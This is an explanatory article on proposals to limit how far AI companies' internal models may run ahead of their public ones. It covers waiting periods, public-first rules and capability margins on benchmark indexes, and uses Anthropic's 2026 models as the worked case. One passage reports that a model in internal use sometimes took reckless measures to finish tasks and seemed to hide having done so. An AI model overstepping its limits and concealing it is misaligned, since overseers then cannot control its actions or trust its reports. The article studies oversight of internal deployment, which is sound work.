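# Limits on the gap between AI companies' internal and public models

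## Why AI companies use their strongest models before releasing them

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use those models internally before offering them to anyone else. This head start usually lasts weeks or months, and some models are never released to the public. During that time, a company's staff have a better tool than any customer, rival, university or government, and they use it, among other things, to build the next model. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would limit this head start.

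These companies are frontier developers, meaning that their models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words and distinguishes it from development, the earlier stage in which a tool exists but nobody works with it yet. The word "only" excludes models that a company keeps using internally, for example to write code, after releasing them to customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore applies the term to any model that does privileged work in a lab, such as AI research or generating training data,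 and calls the ones that outsiders cannot get "unreleased models". Under this broader and more practical usage, internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, whether or not others have it too.

Public release means that outside customers can use a model through an app or a programming interface, with safeguards consisting of training to refuse dangerous requests, filters, and monitoring. The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model a company uses itself and the best it offers the public. The lag is this gap measured in time, from the first internal use of a model to the public release of that model or an equal one.

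### One model, from training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model, gives enough dates to follow one case through. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and test results.)

Anthropic first pretrained the model on a very large body of text made up of web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. It then post-trained the model to be an assistant that follows the company's published principles. During training, Anthropic saved snapshots of the unfinished model. It also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which its testers used to see what the model was capable of.

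Early results suggested that this model would be much stronger than its predecessors. For the first time, Anthropic ran a 24-hour check for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour against its developers' intentions, before letting staff use a model widely, because it feared damage to its own computer systems. The model passed, and an early version went into use across the company on 24 February 2026. From that day, employees had a much stronger model than Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released to customers less than three weeks earlier.

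Anthropic's staff came to use Claude Mythos Preview broadly, with more permissions and less frequent supervision than they had given earlier models, according to a passage of its system card reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and early versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only during this monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. This supports leaving some time between training and release, since a company's own staff can find faults that a day of testing does not.

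Anthropic's tests also showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced the model, gave access to a small group of organisations for defensive security work, and said it would not make the model generally available.

Safeguards took another two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that both run on the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate programs that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, frontier AI development or distillation, which is training another model on this one's outputs to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8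 answers instead. On other requests, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had trained up to then, so for most purposes the public now had a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview. The lag was fifteen weeks. Access stopped three days later, on 12 June, after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a software vendor's archive page.

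### AI that helps to build AI

Employees of a frontier developer use its models for ordinary office work, but the use that matters most for the gap is AI research and development, the work of making AI models more capable. This includes writing the software that trains them, generating and sorting training data, running experiments, and testing the results. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Research output may have grown far less, since the amount of code is only a loose measure of it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them described a similar path ahead, in which models first speed up human researchers, then take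 over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone.

That path would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and trains its successor without human help, and each successor does the same, but better. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened and was not inevitable. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect diminishing returns to prevent one. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, yet 20 of their 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those interviews are now old, and by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing in *We Must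 Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer.

A head start can matter even if AI does not fully automate AI research. If a model makes research even somewhat faster, a company with sole access to it will develop the next model sooner, and will then have sole access to that one too.

### How long the lags have been

Published lags are hard to compare because people measure them from different events. For GPT-4, the usual example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts the end of training in August 2022, and Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, dates the release to 14 March 2023, about seven months later. Stix and colleagues instead say the model was available inside OpenAI for six months. OpenAI describes the interval as a time of evaluation, adversarial testing and repeated improvement, so it is unclear how much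 real work its staff did with GPT-4 before March. The lag in the strict sense could be a good deal shorter than either figure.

The ten-month gap often given for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, is less well supported. The figure comes from *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 essay by Buck and Anders from the AI safety group Redwood Research. It counts from November 2023, when an OpenAI system known as "Q*" already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. That interval shows how long OpenAI kept an important advance to itself. It doesn't start at the end of o1's training or the beginning of its internal use, and Q* may have been much weaker than o1.

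In 2025 the intervals look shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that an AI model researched and a person spot-checked, lists when outside testers first got access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received a version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the launch on 7 August. Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch that September and had less than a week to evaluate it. The institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which launched on 5 February 2026. These testing windows give only a minimum for how long a company used a model internally before launch, since it may have used the model for weeks before giving outsiders access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) allows for this possibility in the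 case of GPT-5.

| Model | Clock starts | What that date marks | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | End of training | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 | An internal forerunner existed | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | Outside testers got a first version | Public release, 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
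| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Wide internal use began | Announcement and partner access, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Wide internal use began | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |

Only Mythos Preview has a firm date for the start of internal use, so the table cannot establish a trend in the lag between internal use and public release. A short lag for one model can also hide a long lag for a better one. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) noted that the public would not get that model for months.

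Still, people who follow the companies closely agree that the waits before release had become shorter by early 2026, and they attribute this to competition. Buck and Anders argue that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Buck guessed that, for AI safety work, access to a company's private information was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median answer from staff he had asked at AI companies was similar. His estimate covers more than model access and predates most of the acceleration that Amodei describes, but it suggests the gap was modest in the spring of 2026.

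### Reasons to release and reasons to hold back

The most obvious reason to release a model is money. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on training, so they need paying customers and confident investors. Ten researchers mentioned this pressure in interviews by Field and colleagues. One of them, a startup founder, thought that people overestimate the chance of secret models because the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show growing revenue. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that holds back its best model while a rival sells a comparable one loses customers and gains little by waiting.

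But the model is also valuable as a researcher. Stix and colleagues make this argument most fully in Apollo's April 2025 primer. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour. Once a model can do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers could have the equivalent of tens of millions, and Stix and colleagues expect the income from selling access to be small compared with the value of that labour. Selling access would also give competitors the same labour. If the first company to build human-level AI takes most of the market, a company has a strong reason to wind down its public releases and keep quiet about the models it has.

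Stix and colleagues admit that they found little public evidence of this happening, and their forecast rests more on companies' incentives than on past behavior. One of their examples is Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 but opened to outsiders only in early 2024, a delay they credit to OpenAI's caution. Another is Safe Superintelligence, a company that says its only product will be a superintelligent system, and so presumably will release nothing before that.

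Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep models with advanced coding or research skills increasingly to themselves. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release a model that meaningfully speeds up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep it internal, a fifth expected release, and the others gave mixed answers, several saying that it would vary by company. The group is small, and those who accepted, out of 182 people invited, may well be the ones who take the subject most seriously. Twelve mentioned the advantage over competitors as a reason to keep models internal. Ten mentioned computing power, because a chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time; one guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six mentioned the risk that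 others would copy or misuse the model. A company could also keep a large model internal and use it to train the smaller, cheaper models that it sells.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the gap will widen by default (Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). When models improve faster, a one-month lag leaves a larger difference in capability. He also expects the lag itself to grow, because release work takes time away from building the next model. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, involve its lawyers and press office, and train the model for tasks such as slide design that its own researchers do not need. Public reaction may also discourage release. Once each release visibly threatens another group of workers, a company may fear that the next one will provoke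 government action, whereas internal work draws no such reaction. Concern about misuse also grows as models become more capable, to the point that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly doubt that their strongest internal models can ever be released safely (Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, citing Axios).

Patel disagrees less than it seems with those who point to shrinking lags. Competition shortened the lags when several companies were close together, whereas Patel is describing a company with a clear lead. Buck and Anders themselves expect the trend to reverse if one developer's models speed up its research so much that it no longer fears being overtaken, and Delaney and colleagues likewise think that reluctance to help competitors could widen the gap. No recorded lag tests this, because none comes from a company with a secure lead. Mythos Preview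 is also a poor test, because Anthropic gave misuse as its reason for holding the model back and released an equally capable one once it had filters. One of those filters blocks work on frontier AI models, so Anthropic could earn money from Fable 5 without giving rivals its full research ability. This weakens the commercial case for keeping a model secret while preserving the company's research advantage.

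California and New York already require frontier developers to publish plans for managing the risks of internal use, though neither state sets a minimum standard for those plans, as Delaney and colleagues explain. The proposals of late 2026 go further and would bar a company from running internal models much stronger than the ones it offers the public. The limit can be a length of time, such as a number of days between internal use and release, or a difference in capability, such as a number of points on an agreed test.

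## Limits set in time

A time limit can control either when the public gets a model or when the company's own researchers may start using it to build the next one. Proposals that sound alike often control different dates, so it helps to separate three kinds of rule before looking at the exact terms of any proposal.

Under a release deadline, a company that starts using a new model internally has a fixed time, such as three months, to release it or stop using it. This is the most direct way to limit the lag between internal use and public release. The main proposals of late 2026 take other forms, so the deadline is included here as a logical alternative to compare them with.

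Under a waiting period, a company must wait a set time after training a model before using it to improve future models. The rule does not require the company to ever release the model. A company could wait 60 days, use the model to help develop its successor, and keep both private indefinitely.

Under a public-first rule, a company may use a model to build its successor only after releasing that model to the public. If the rule also requires some weeks of public use first, the gap becomes negative for AI research, meaning that customers have a newer model than the company's researchers are using.

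Most waiting periods and public-first rules restrict only the use of a new model for AI research, so a company's lawyers and accountants might use it from the first day. The lag starts at the first internal use of any kind, so it could be positive even if the researchers get the model last.

### The terms of each proposal

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, made the earliest of these proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August 2026. Its best guess was that companies should wait a minimum period, "perhaps 9 months", after a model finishes training before using it for AI research and development. The rule would cover assistance as well as independent research, so a researcher could not have a newer model write the code for an experiment. The group assumed that the US government would impose the rule and that auditors inside the companies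 would check what the models were doing.

Formally, this is a waiting period, since it doesn't require companies to release anything. But the AI Futures Project expects that it would probably create a "negative internal-public gap". That is plausible, because nine months is longer than the roughly seven between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and a company that cannot use its best model for research has little reason not to sell it in the meantime. Still, a company that preferred secrecy could keep the model unreleased for the full nine months without breaking the rule.

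The nine-month figure is tentative. The group wrote the post after about a week of brainstorming, and said it had evaluated limits on AI use in research less deeply than its main recommendations, which concern how companies divide their computing power. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger inspired one of those recommendations, a minimum share of computing power for safety research. The post does not credit him with the nine-month rule, although he argued in November for blocking internal deployment to slow AI development, mostly within a system of risk assessments.

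That argument prompted a follow-up on 24 November from elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They call a rule of this type a deployment lag and allow two versions. Under the age version, researchers may only use models that are at least a certain number of months old. Under the capability version, they may use any model no more capable than those the company had trained by that many months ago. If a company trains a small new model that only matches an older one, its researchers can use it immediately under the capability version but must wait months under the age version.

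elifland and romeo also distinguish an internal-only lag from a "uniform" one, which covers external deployment too. Only an internal-only lag can put the public ahead of the company's researchers. A uniform lag delays both, and leaves the gap between them roughly where it was.

On the same day, Jacob Brinton proposed a simpler rule in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under his rule, companies may use only publicly released models for internal research and development. The rule specifies no number of days, and research use may begin at the moment of release, so the gap for research can fall to zero but need not become negative. Brinton wants the public to be able to see an intelligence explosion if one happens, and he thinks the lag between internal and public models needlessly intensifies the race between developers. He concedes that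 his rule would not slow AI development enough on its own, but recommends it because it is clear and would cost the companies little revenue.

Amodei (2026) followed on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He treats the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum from work companies have done for years, such as having models write code to filter data, to full recursive self-improvement. A law has to draw a line somewhere between the two, and Amodei would base it on the model's age instead of the type of task.

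The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). During that time, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor in check. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, project a modest delay because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

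Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. Whenever it trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later ones more capable. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes the commitment. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and says the number of days may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

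Fourteen days is between a quarter and a sixth of the wait Amodei recommends for the industry. Häggström, a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Amodei's remarks about a separate delay suggest that he is concerned about falling behind them. Anthropic had also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial in a race" where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company that waited 60 or 90 days alone might lose much of such a lead, though it would lose less time than it waited because its researchers would still have the previous model.

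The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. If a new model completes its 14-day wait while releases are still paused, Anthropic's researchers may use it to develop the next model even though no customer can use it.

Patel addressed this weakness on 2 December. He endorsed Amodei's waiting period but wanted the public to have the model during it. Under his amendment, a company could use a model to build its successor only after at least 90 days of public deployment. The count would start on the day of release instead of at the end of training, so the total delay would be longer than 90 days for any model that needs more work before release.

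Patel would not require companies to release every model, and he thinks they should take time after training to make a model honest and helpful and to build its safeguards. He also accepts that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, because otherwise foreign competitors could use it to build their own next models while American companies were still waiting. Under his rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research earlier in 2026 unless Fable had also been available to the public. He would apply the rule to the whole industry, partly because he thinks a model that is too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor.

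### The same model under each rule

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and has it ready for release on 1 March. The table shows when the company may start using the model for AI research if the release is on schedule and if it is three months late.

| Rule | Research use begins if release is on 1 March | Research use begins if release slips to 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month release deadline | 1 January | 1 January, with a break from 1 April to 1 June |
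| 14-day wait | 15 January | 15 January |
| Public release first, no further wait | 1 March | 1 June |
| 60-day wait | 2 March | 2 March |
| 90-day wait | 1 April | 1 April |
| 90 days of public use first | 30 May | 30 August |
| Minimum age of nine months | 1 October | 1 October |

When the release is on time, researchers' starting dates under Brinton's rule and a 60-day wait differ by only one day. When the release is delayed, researchers under the 60-day wait still begin on 2 March and have the model for 91 days before customers do, whereas under Brinton's rule they begin when customers do. If the company decides never to release the model, Brinton's rule and Patel's both keep it out of AI research permanently, while the waiting periods end on the same dates as before.

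The nine-month rule gives the public the longest head start, seven months if the release is on time and four if it is late. It does this only because the wait is longer than the time needed to prepare the release. A 90-day wait gives customers a one-month head start if the release is on time and none if it is late.

The release deadline has a serious loophole. The company can start using its model on 1 January to build a successor, withdraw the model on 1 April, and start using the successor the next day. It would then have obeyed the rule without releasing anything to the public. If each model helps to build the next within three months, the company can repeat this indefinitely while the gap in capability grows. A workable deadline would therefore have to apply to a level of capability. By 1 April, the public would need to have a model at least as good as the one the company started using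 on 1 January, even if the company had since withdrawn that model.

The dates for Claude Mythos Preview show roughly how these limits would have worked. Anthropic put an early version into wide internal use on 24 February 2026 and released the comparable Fable 5 on 9 June. A three-month release deadline would have expired on 24 May, so Anthropic would have had to release 16 days sooner or withdraw the model from its staff. Brinton's rule would have allowed AI research with the model from 9 June, and Patel's from 7 September at the earliest, 90 days after the release. Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release, so a law of this kind would have to specify whether the 90 days keep running during an interruption.

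The waiting periods would run from the date when training ended. If that was also 24 February, a 60-day wait would have expired on 25 April and a 90-day wait on 25 May. Even the 90-day wait, the upper end of Amodei's range, would have given Anthropic's researchers the model about two weeks before the public. The nine-month rule would have kept it from them until 24 November. Anthropic might have prepared the release faster under any of these rules, particularly one that made its own research wait for the public release.

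### What starts the clock

A public release is the easiest starting point to verify because customers can see it. Patel's 90 days run from that date, and Brinton's rule requires only that date. An inspector would still have to find out whether researchers had used the model too early, but nobody could dispute when the permitted period began.

A release deadline would run from the first internal use, which outsiders cannot see. Brinton notes that METR, in its report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, plots each internal version by the date when most employees could use it. That date works well for a chart, but using it as a legal definition would invite abuse, because a company could give a model to only its hundred best researchers and the deadline would never begin to run. The deadline would have to run from the first real work anyone does with the model, and the company would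 have to log that date and let an auditor see the log.

The waiting periods run from the end of training, which is the hardest date to establish. Some of the snapshots, or checkpoints, that a developer saves during training are useful long before the final version exists, as an early version of Mythos Preview was to Anthropic's staff. If a 14-day or 60-day waiting period starts only when the company declares the last stage of training complete, researchers could already have used unfinished versions for weeks, so the wait would delay little.

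*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) gives the most detailed answer to this problem. It proposes a separate waiting period for each checkpoint. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, and for a set number of days after that may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults take longer to find in more capable models, such as faults that appear only when many copies work together or when a model works on one task for a long time. Because any change to the weights changes the hash, a company could not file an early version and then substitute a better one at the end of the wait.

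This rule is broader than Amodei's because it blocks all ordinary internal work, not only AI research. The company can still keep training the same weights during the wait. annawang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint as well, but decided against it because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one halted their work, and because new research ideas would accumulate during the halt and could then produce a sudden jump.

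Continual updates make the starting date even harder to define. Companies often improve a model in small steps, and neither Amodei's proposal nor Anthropic's commitment clearly covers every step. Amodei's wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's to one that advances the frontier. For example, a law might count an improvement as significant at three points on some test, while a company's updates add one point a month. If the company compares each update with the previous month's version, no update reaches three points, and the company never has to wait again, however good the model becomes. annawang's version compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so the third update triggers a new wait.

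A stricter law could require a waiting period for every update, however small. Lifland assumes this when he estimates the effect of Amodei's proposal, and calls the assumption generous. Research could continue as long as each version had its own waiting period. If a company updated its model every Monday, its researchers would use the version from about 60 days earlier and get a slightly better one each week. But if all versions sold under one name shared a single waiting period that restarted with every update, the researchers would never get to use any of them.

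Making every update wait also delays repairs. Suppose staff find that a model in internal use sometimes deletes files it should leave alone, and the company trains a corrected version. That version must wait 60 days, or nine months under the AI Futures Project's rule, while researchers may keep using the faulty one. One option that annawang lists would reduce this problem by starting the count from an earlier checkpoint that is sufficiently similar to the model the company wants to use. Most of the faulty version's waiting time would then count toward the corrected version's. But somebody would have to judge the similarity, and a company would have an incentive to describe a real improvement as a repair.

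Public-first rules avoid some of these difficulties. They bar companies from using an unreleased checkpoint for AI research, however long ago it was trained, so nobody has to decide when training ended. Outsiders can also record when each public update is released. The difficulty is instead in comparing the internal and public models, because the public one may have filters that the internal one lacks, or a few weeks less training.

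## Limits set in capability

A limit can also ignore dates and compare the models themselves. At every moment, the score of the best model a company uses internally, minus the score of the best model it offers the public, must then be at most some margin m:

score of best internal model in use − score of best public model ≤ m

The scores come from an agreed test or from a capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number.

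The gap between internal and public models can be calculated for Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on its released and unreleased models on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the index scores. Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, scored 179.4 points. Three internal models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The November model was the strongest in use inside the company, so the gap was 6.9 points.

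If m were 5, Anthropic's staff could not use any model that scored above 184.4. They would have to stop using the November model but could keep using the September one. If Anthropic released the September model, the limit would rise to 186.8 and the November model would be lawful again. A company could keep its best model private indefinitely, provided the best public model stayed within m points of it. If m were zero, the rule would be close to Brinton's, except that staff could still use a private model that scored no higher than the public one.

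The public score can also fall. When customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best public score would have dropped to that of an older model, and Anthropic could have breached a limit on the margin without doing anything. A law would need a grace period for such cases.

A capability limit would also have to specify whose public models count. In Kaplan's data, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2. If companies could go 5 points above their own public models, OpenAI could use a model at 181.4 internally. If Anthropic's model counted too, OpenAI could go up to 184.4, eight points above anything it sells. Comparing each company only with its own products prevents this, but it sets a lower limit for companies that are behind than for the leader.

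An absolute ceiling instead fixes a score, X, and bars companies from using any model above X for AI research, regardless of which models are public. The AI Futures Project mentions this as an alternative to its nine-month rule. It thinks a ceiling that never moved would be feasible for the United States alone only if X were fairly high, presumably because foreign developers would otherwise catch up. With X at 180, Anthropic could use Fable 5.2 for AI research but not the September or November model, even if it released them. A ceiling limits how capable the AI doing AI research can become without requiring companies to release anything, whereas a margin lets internal and public models improve indefinitely as long as they stay close together.

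### How an index turns test results into points

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A single benchmark is a poor basis for a margin, because new models soon solve nearly all of its tasks, after which it no longer shows further improvement. The research group Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, very hard mathematics and repairs to real software, into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and publishes scores for 264 models.

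The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles the statistics behind standardised school exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded results at once. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared, because other models' results link the benchmarks the two were tested on.

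This procedure determines only relative positions, so someone has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit, as with a temperature scale. Epoch AI does this by fixing the scores of reference models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

On a benchmark with an illustrative slope of 0.2, the formula predicts that a model scoring 50% will score 73% after gaining five points on the scale, and 88% after gaining another five. A model that starts at 95% should reach only 98% with the same five-point gain. A five-point gap may therefore be obvious on hard tests and almost invisible on easy ones. Equal distances on the scale also need not be equal steps in useful ability, because the even spacing comes from the formula. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are 4.7 points apart on Anthropic's index, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 are 6.5 points apart.

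Anthropic's index, the AECI, uses Epoch AI's method with more data. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so a score on one index does not translate directly into a score on the other. The two indexes nearly agree on o1, which scores 142.5 on Anthropic's and 142.7 on Epoch AI's. They differ by two points on o3, at 149 and 147, which is a large part of a five-point margin.

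### The gap at Anthropic in 2026

The best evidence on the usual size of the gap comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They were investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not measuring the gap, but their chart of AECI scores over time plots internal snapshots alongside public models, so it also shows the gap.

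Brinton calculated that the gap averaged about 5 points between late February and late September 2026. Two variants of the calculation gave 5.4 and 4.5. On a chart of scores over time, the best internal score forms a staircase that rises whenever staff get a better model, and the best public score forms a lower one that rises with each release. The average gap is the area between the two staircases divided by the length of the period.

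The gap jumped in late February, when Claude Mythos Preview went into wide use at Anthropic, so a calculation starting some months earlier would probably give a lower average. METR's dates for the internal versions could instead make the average too low, because they leave out any earlier use by a smaller group. The chart also covers only Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. All the variants share these weaknesses, so their close agreement does not make the figure more certain.

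An average gap also hides the peaks, which is when a rule that applies at every moment would take effect. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. With Opus 4.6 as the best public model, a margin of 5 would have barred Anthropic's staff from using Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic could have complied by first releasing a smaller model or an unfinished snapshot that scored about 156. Otherwise, the rule would have delayed the monitored internal use that revealed the model's most worrying behaviour.

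The December gap of 6.9 points was wider than Brinton's average, but it did not require a sudden leap. Aaron Staley, a commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), calculated that if models had kept improving at the pace seen from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, they would have reached 185 by mid-November, close to the internal model's 186.3.

### Converting points into months

If progress is steady, the two ways of measuring the gap are linked by a simple formula:

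gap in points = rate of progress × lag

If a company's internal models gain two points a month, and it releases each model three months after starting to use it, its gap is six points.

Anthropic estimated its rate of progress by fitting two straight lines to its models' scores, with a bend at a chosen model. Forecasting AI Futures reports that the estimated rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6.

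| Rate of progress, points a year | A 5-point margin in time | A 2-month lag in points |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 3.9 months | 2.6 |
| 28.8 | 2.1 months | 4.8 |
| 67.4 | 0.9 months | 11.2 |

The highest rate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Even the rise from 153 to 161 in two months amounts to only 48 points a year, and those readings are approximate. The other two rates have better support. The slowest is close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI found on its own index after April 2024. For the middle one, METR used about half a year of further data to estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Multiplying 15.5 points a year by 1.9 gives about 29, and the confidence interval gives a range from 23 to 43.

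The most recent scores point towards the upper part of that range. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points from August to November 2026, or roughly 42 points a year if the interval was three months. At that rate, a 5-point margin would allow a lag of about six weeks.

These conversions vary considerably with the data and method used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other developers' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator who saw only public models would therefore underestimate the speed of progress and set a lag that allowed a wider gap than intended.

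When progress speeds up, a fixed time lag allows a larger capability gap, as Patel pointed out. A two-month lag that meant 2.6 points at the old rate means 7 points at the rate of late 2026. A fixed capability margin keeps the gap the same but leaves less time between internal use and release. At 67.4 points a year, a company would have 27 days, whereas the safeguards for Mythos Preview took about two months.

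Suppose a company needs P months after training to prepare any model for release. During that time its newest models gain P × r points, where r is the monthly rate of progress. If this gain is more than the margin m, staff have to wait P − m/r months after training ends to use a new model, until the public model is close enough. With two months of preparation and a margin of 5 points, there is no wait when progress is 28.8 points a year, but at 67.4 the wait is 1.1 months. The margin then acts as a waiting period that lengthens as progress accelerates, approaching the full preparation time. This assumes a steady series of small improvements; after a large jump like Mythos Preview, the wait could come sooner.

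The company can shorten the wait by preparing releases faster. That rewards efficient safety work, but it also rewards skipping some of it.

A law could set both a time limit and a capability limit and apply whichever is stricter. With limits of three months and five points, a company would reach the time limit first if capability rose by 15.5 points a year, and the capability limit first if capability rose by 28.8 points or more. Combining the limits would cap both the company's advantage in capability and, if progress slowed, its period of exclusive use.

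### When two indexes disagree

Mythos Preview is a useful test of whether a capability index is reliable enough for a legal limit. On Anthropic's index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. But Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index put it on the existing trend.

The two measurements were not independent, because the outside estimate took Anthropic's scores and converted them to Epoch AI's scale, as Todd explains in a footnote. The conversion allowed a comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. Todd suggests that Anthropic had been behind on that scale and may have caught up, in which case a large jump for Anthropic could be an ordinary step for the industry. The conversion may also contain errors. Forecasting AI Futures found that its score for an older Claude model did not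 match the published one. Todd adds that Anthropic had apparently anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high.

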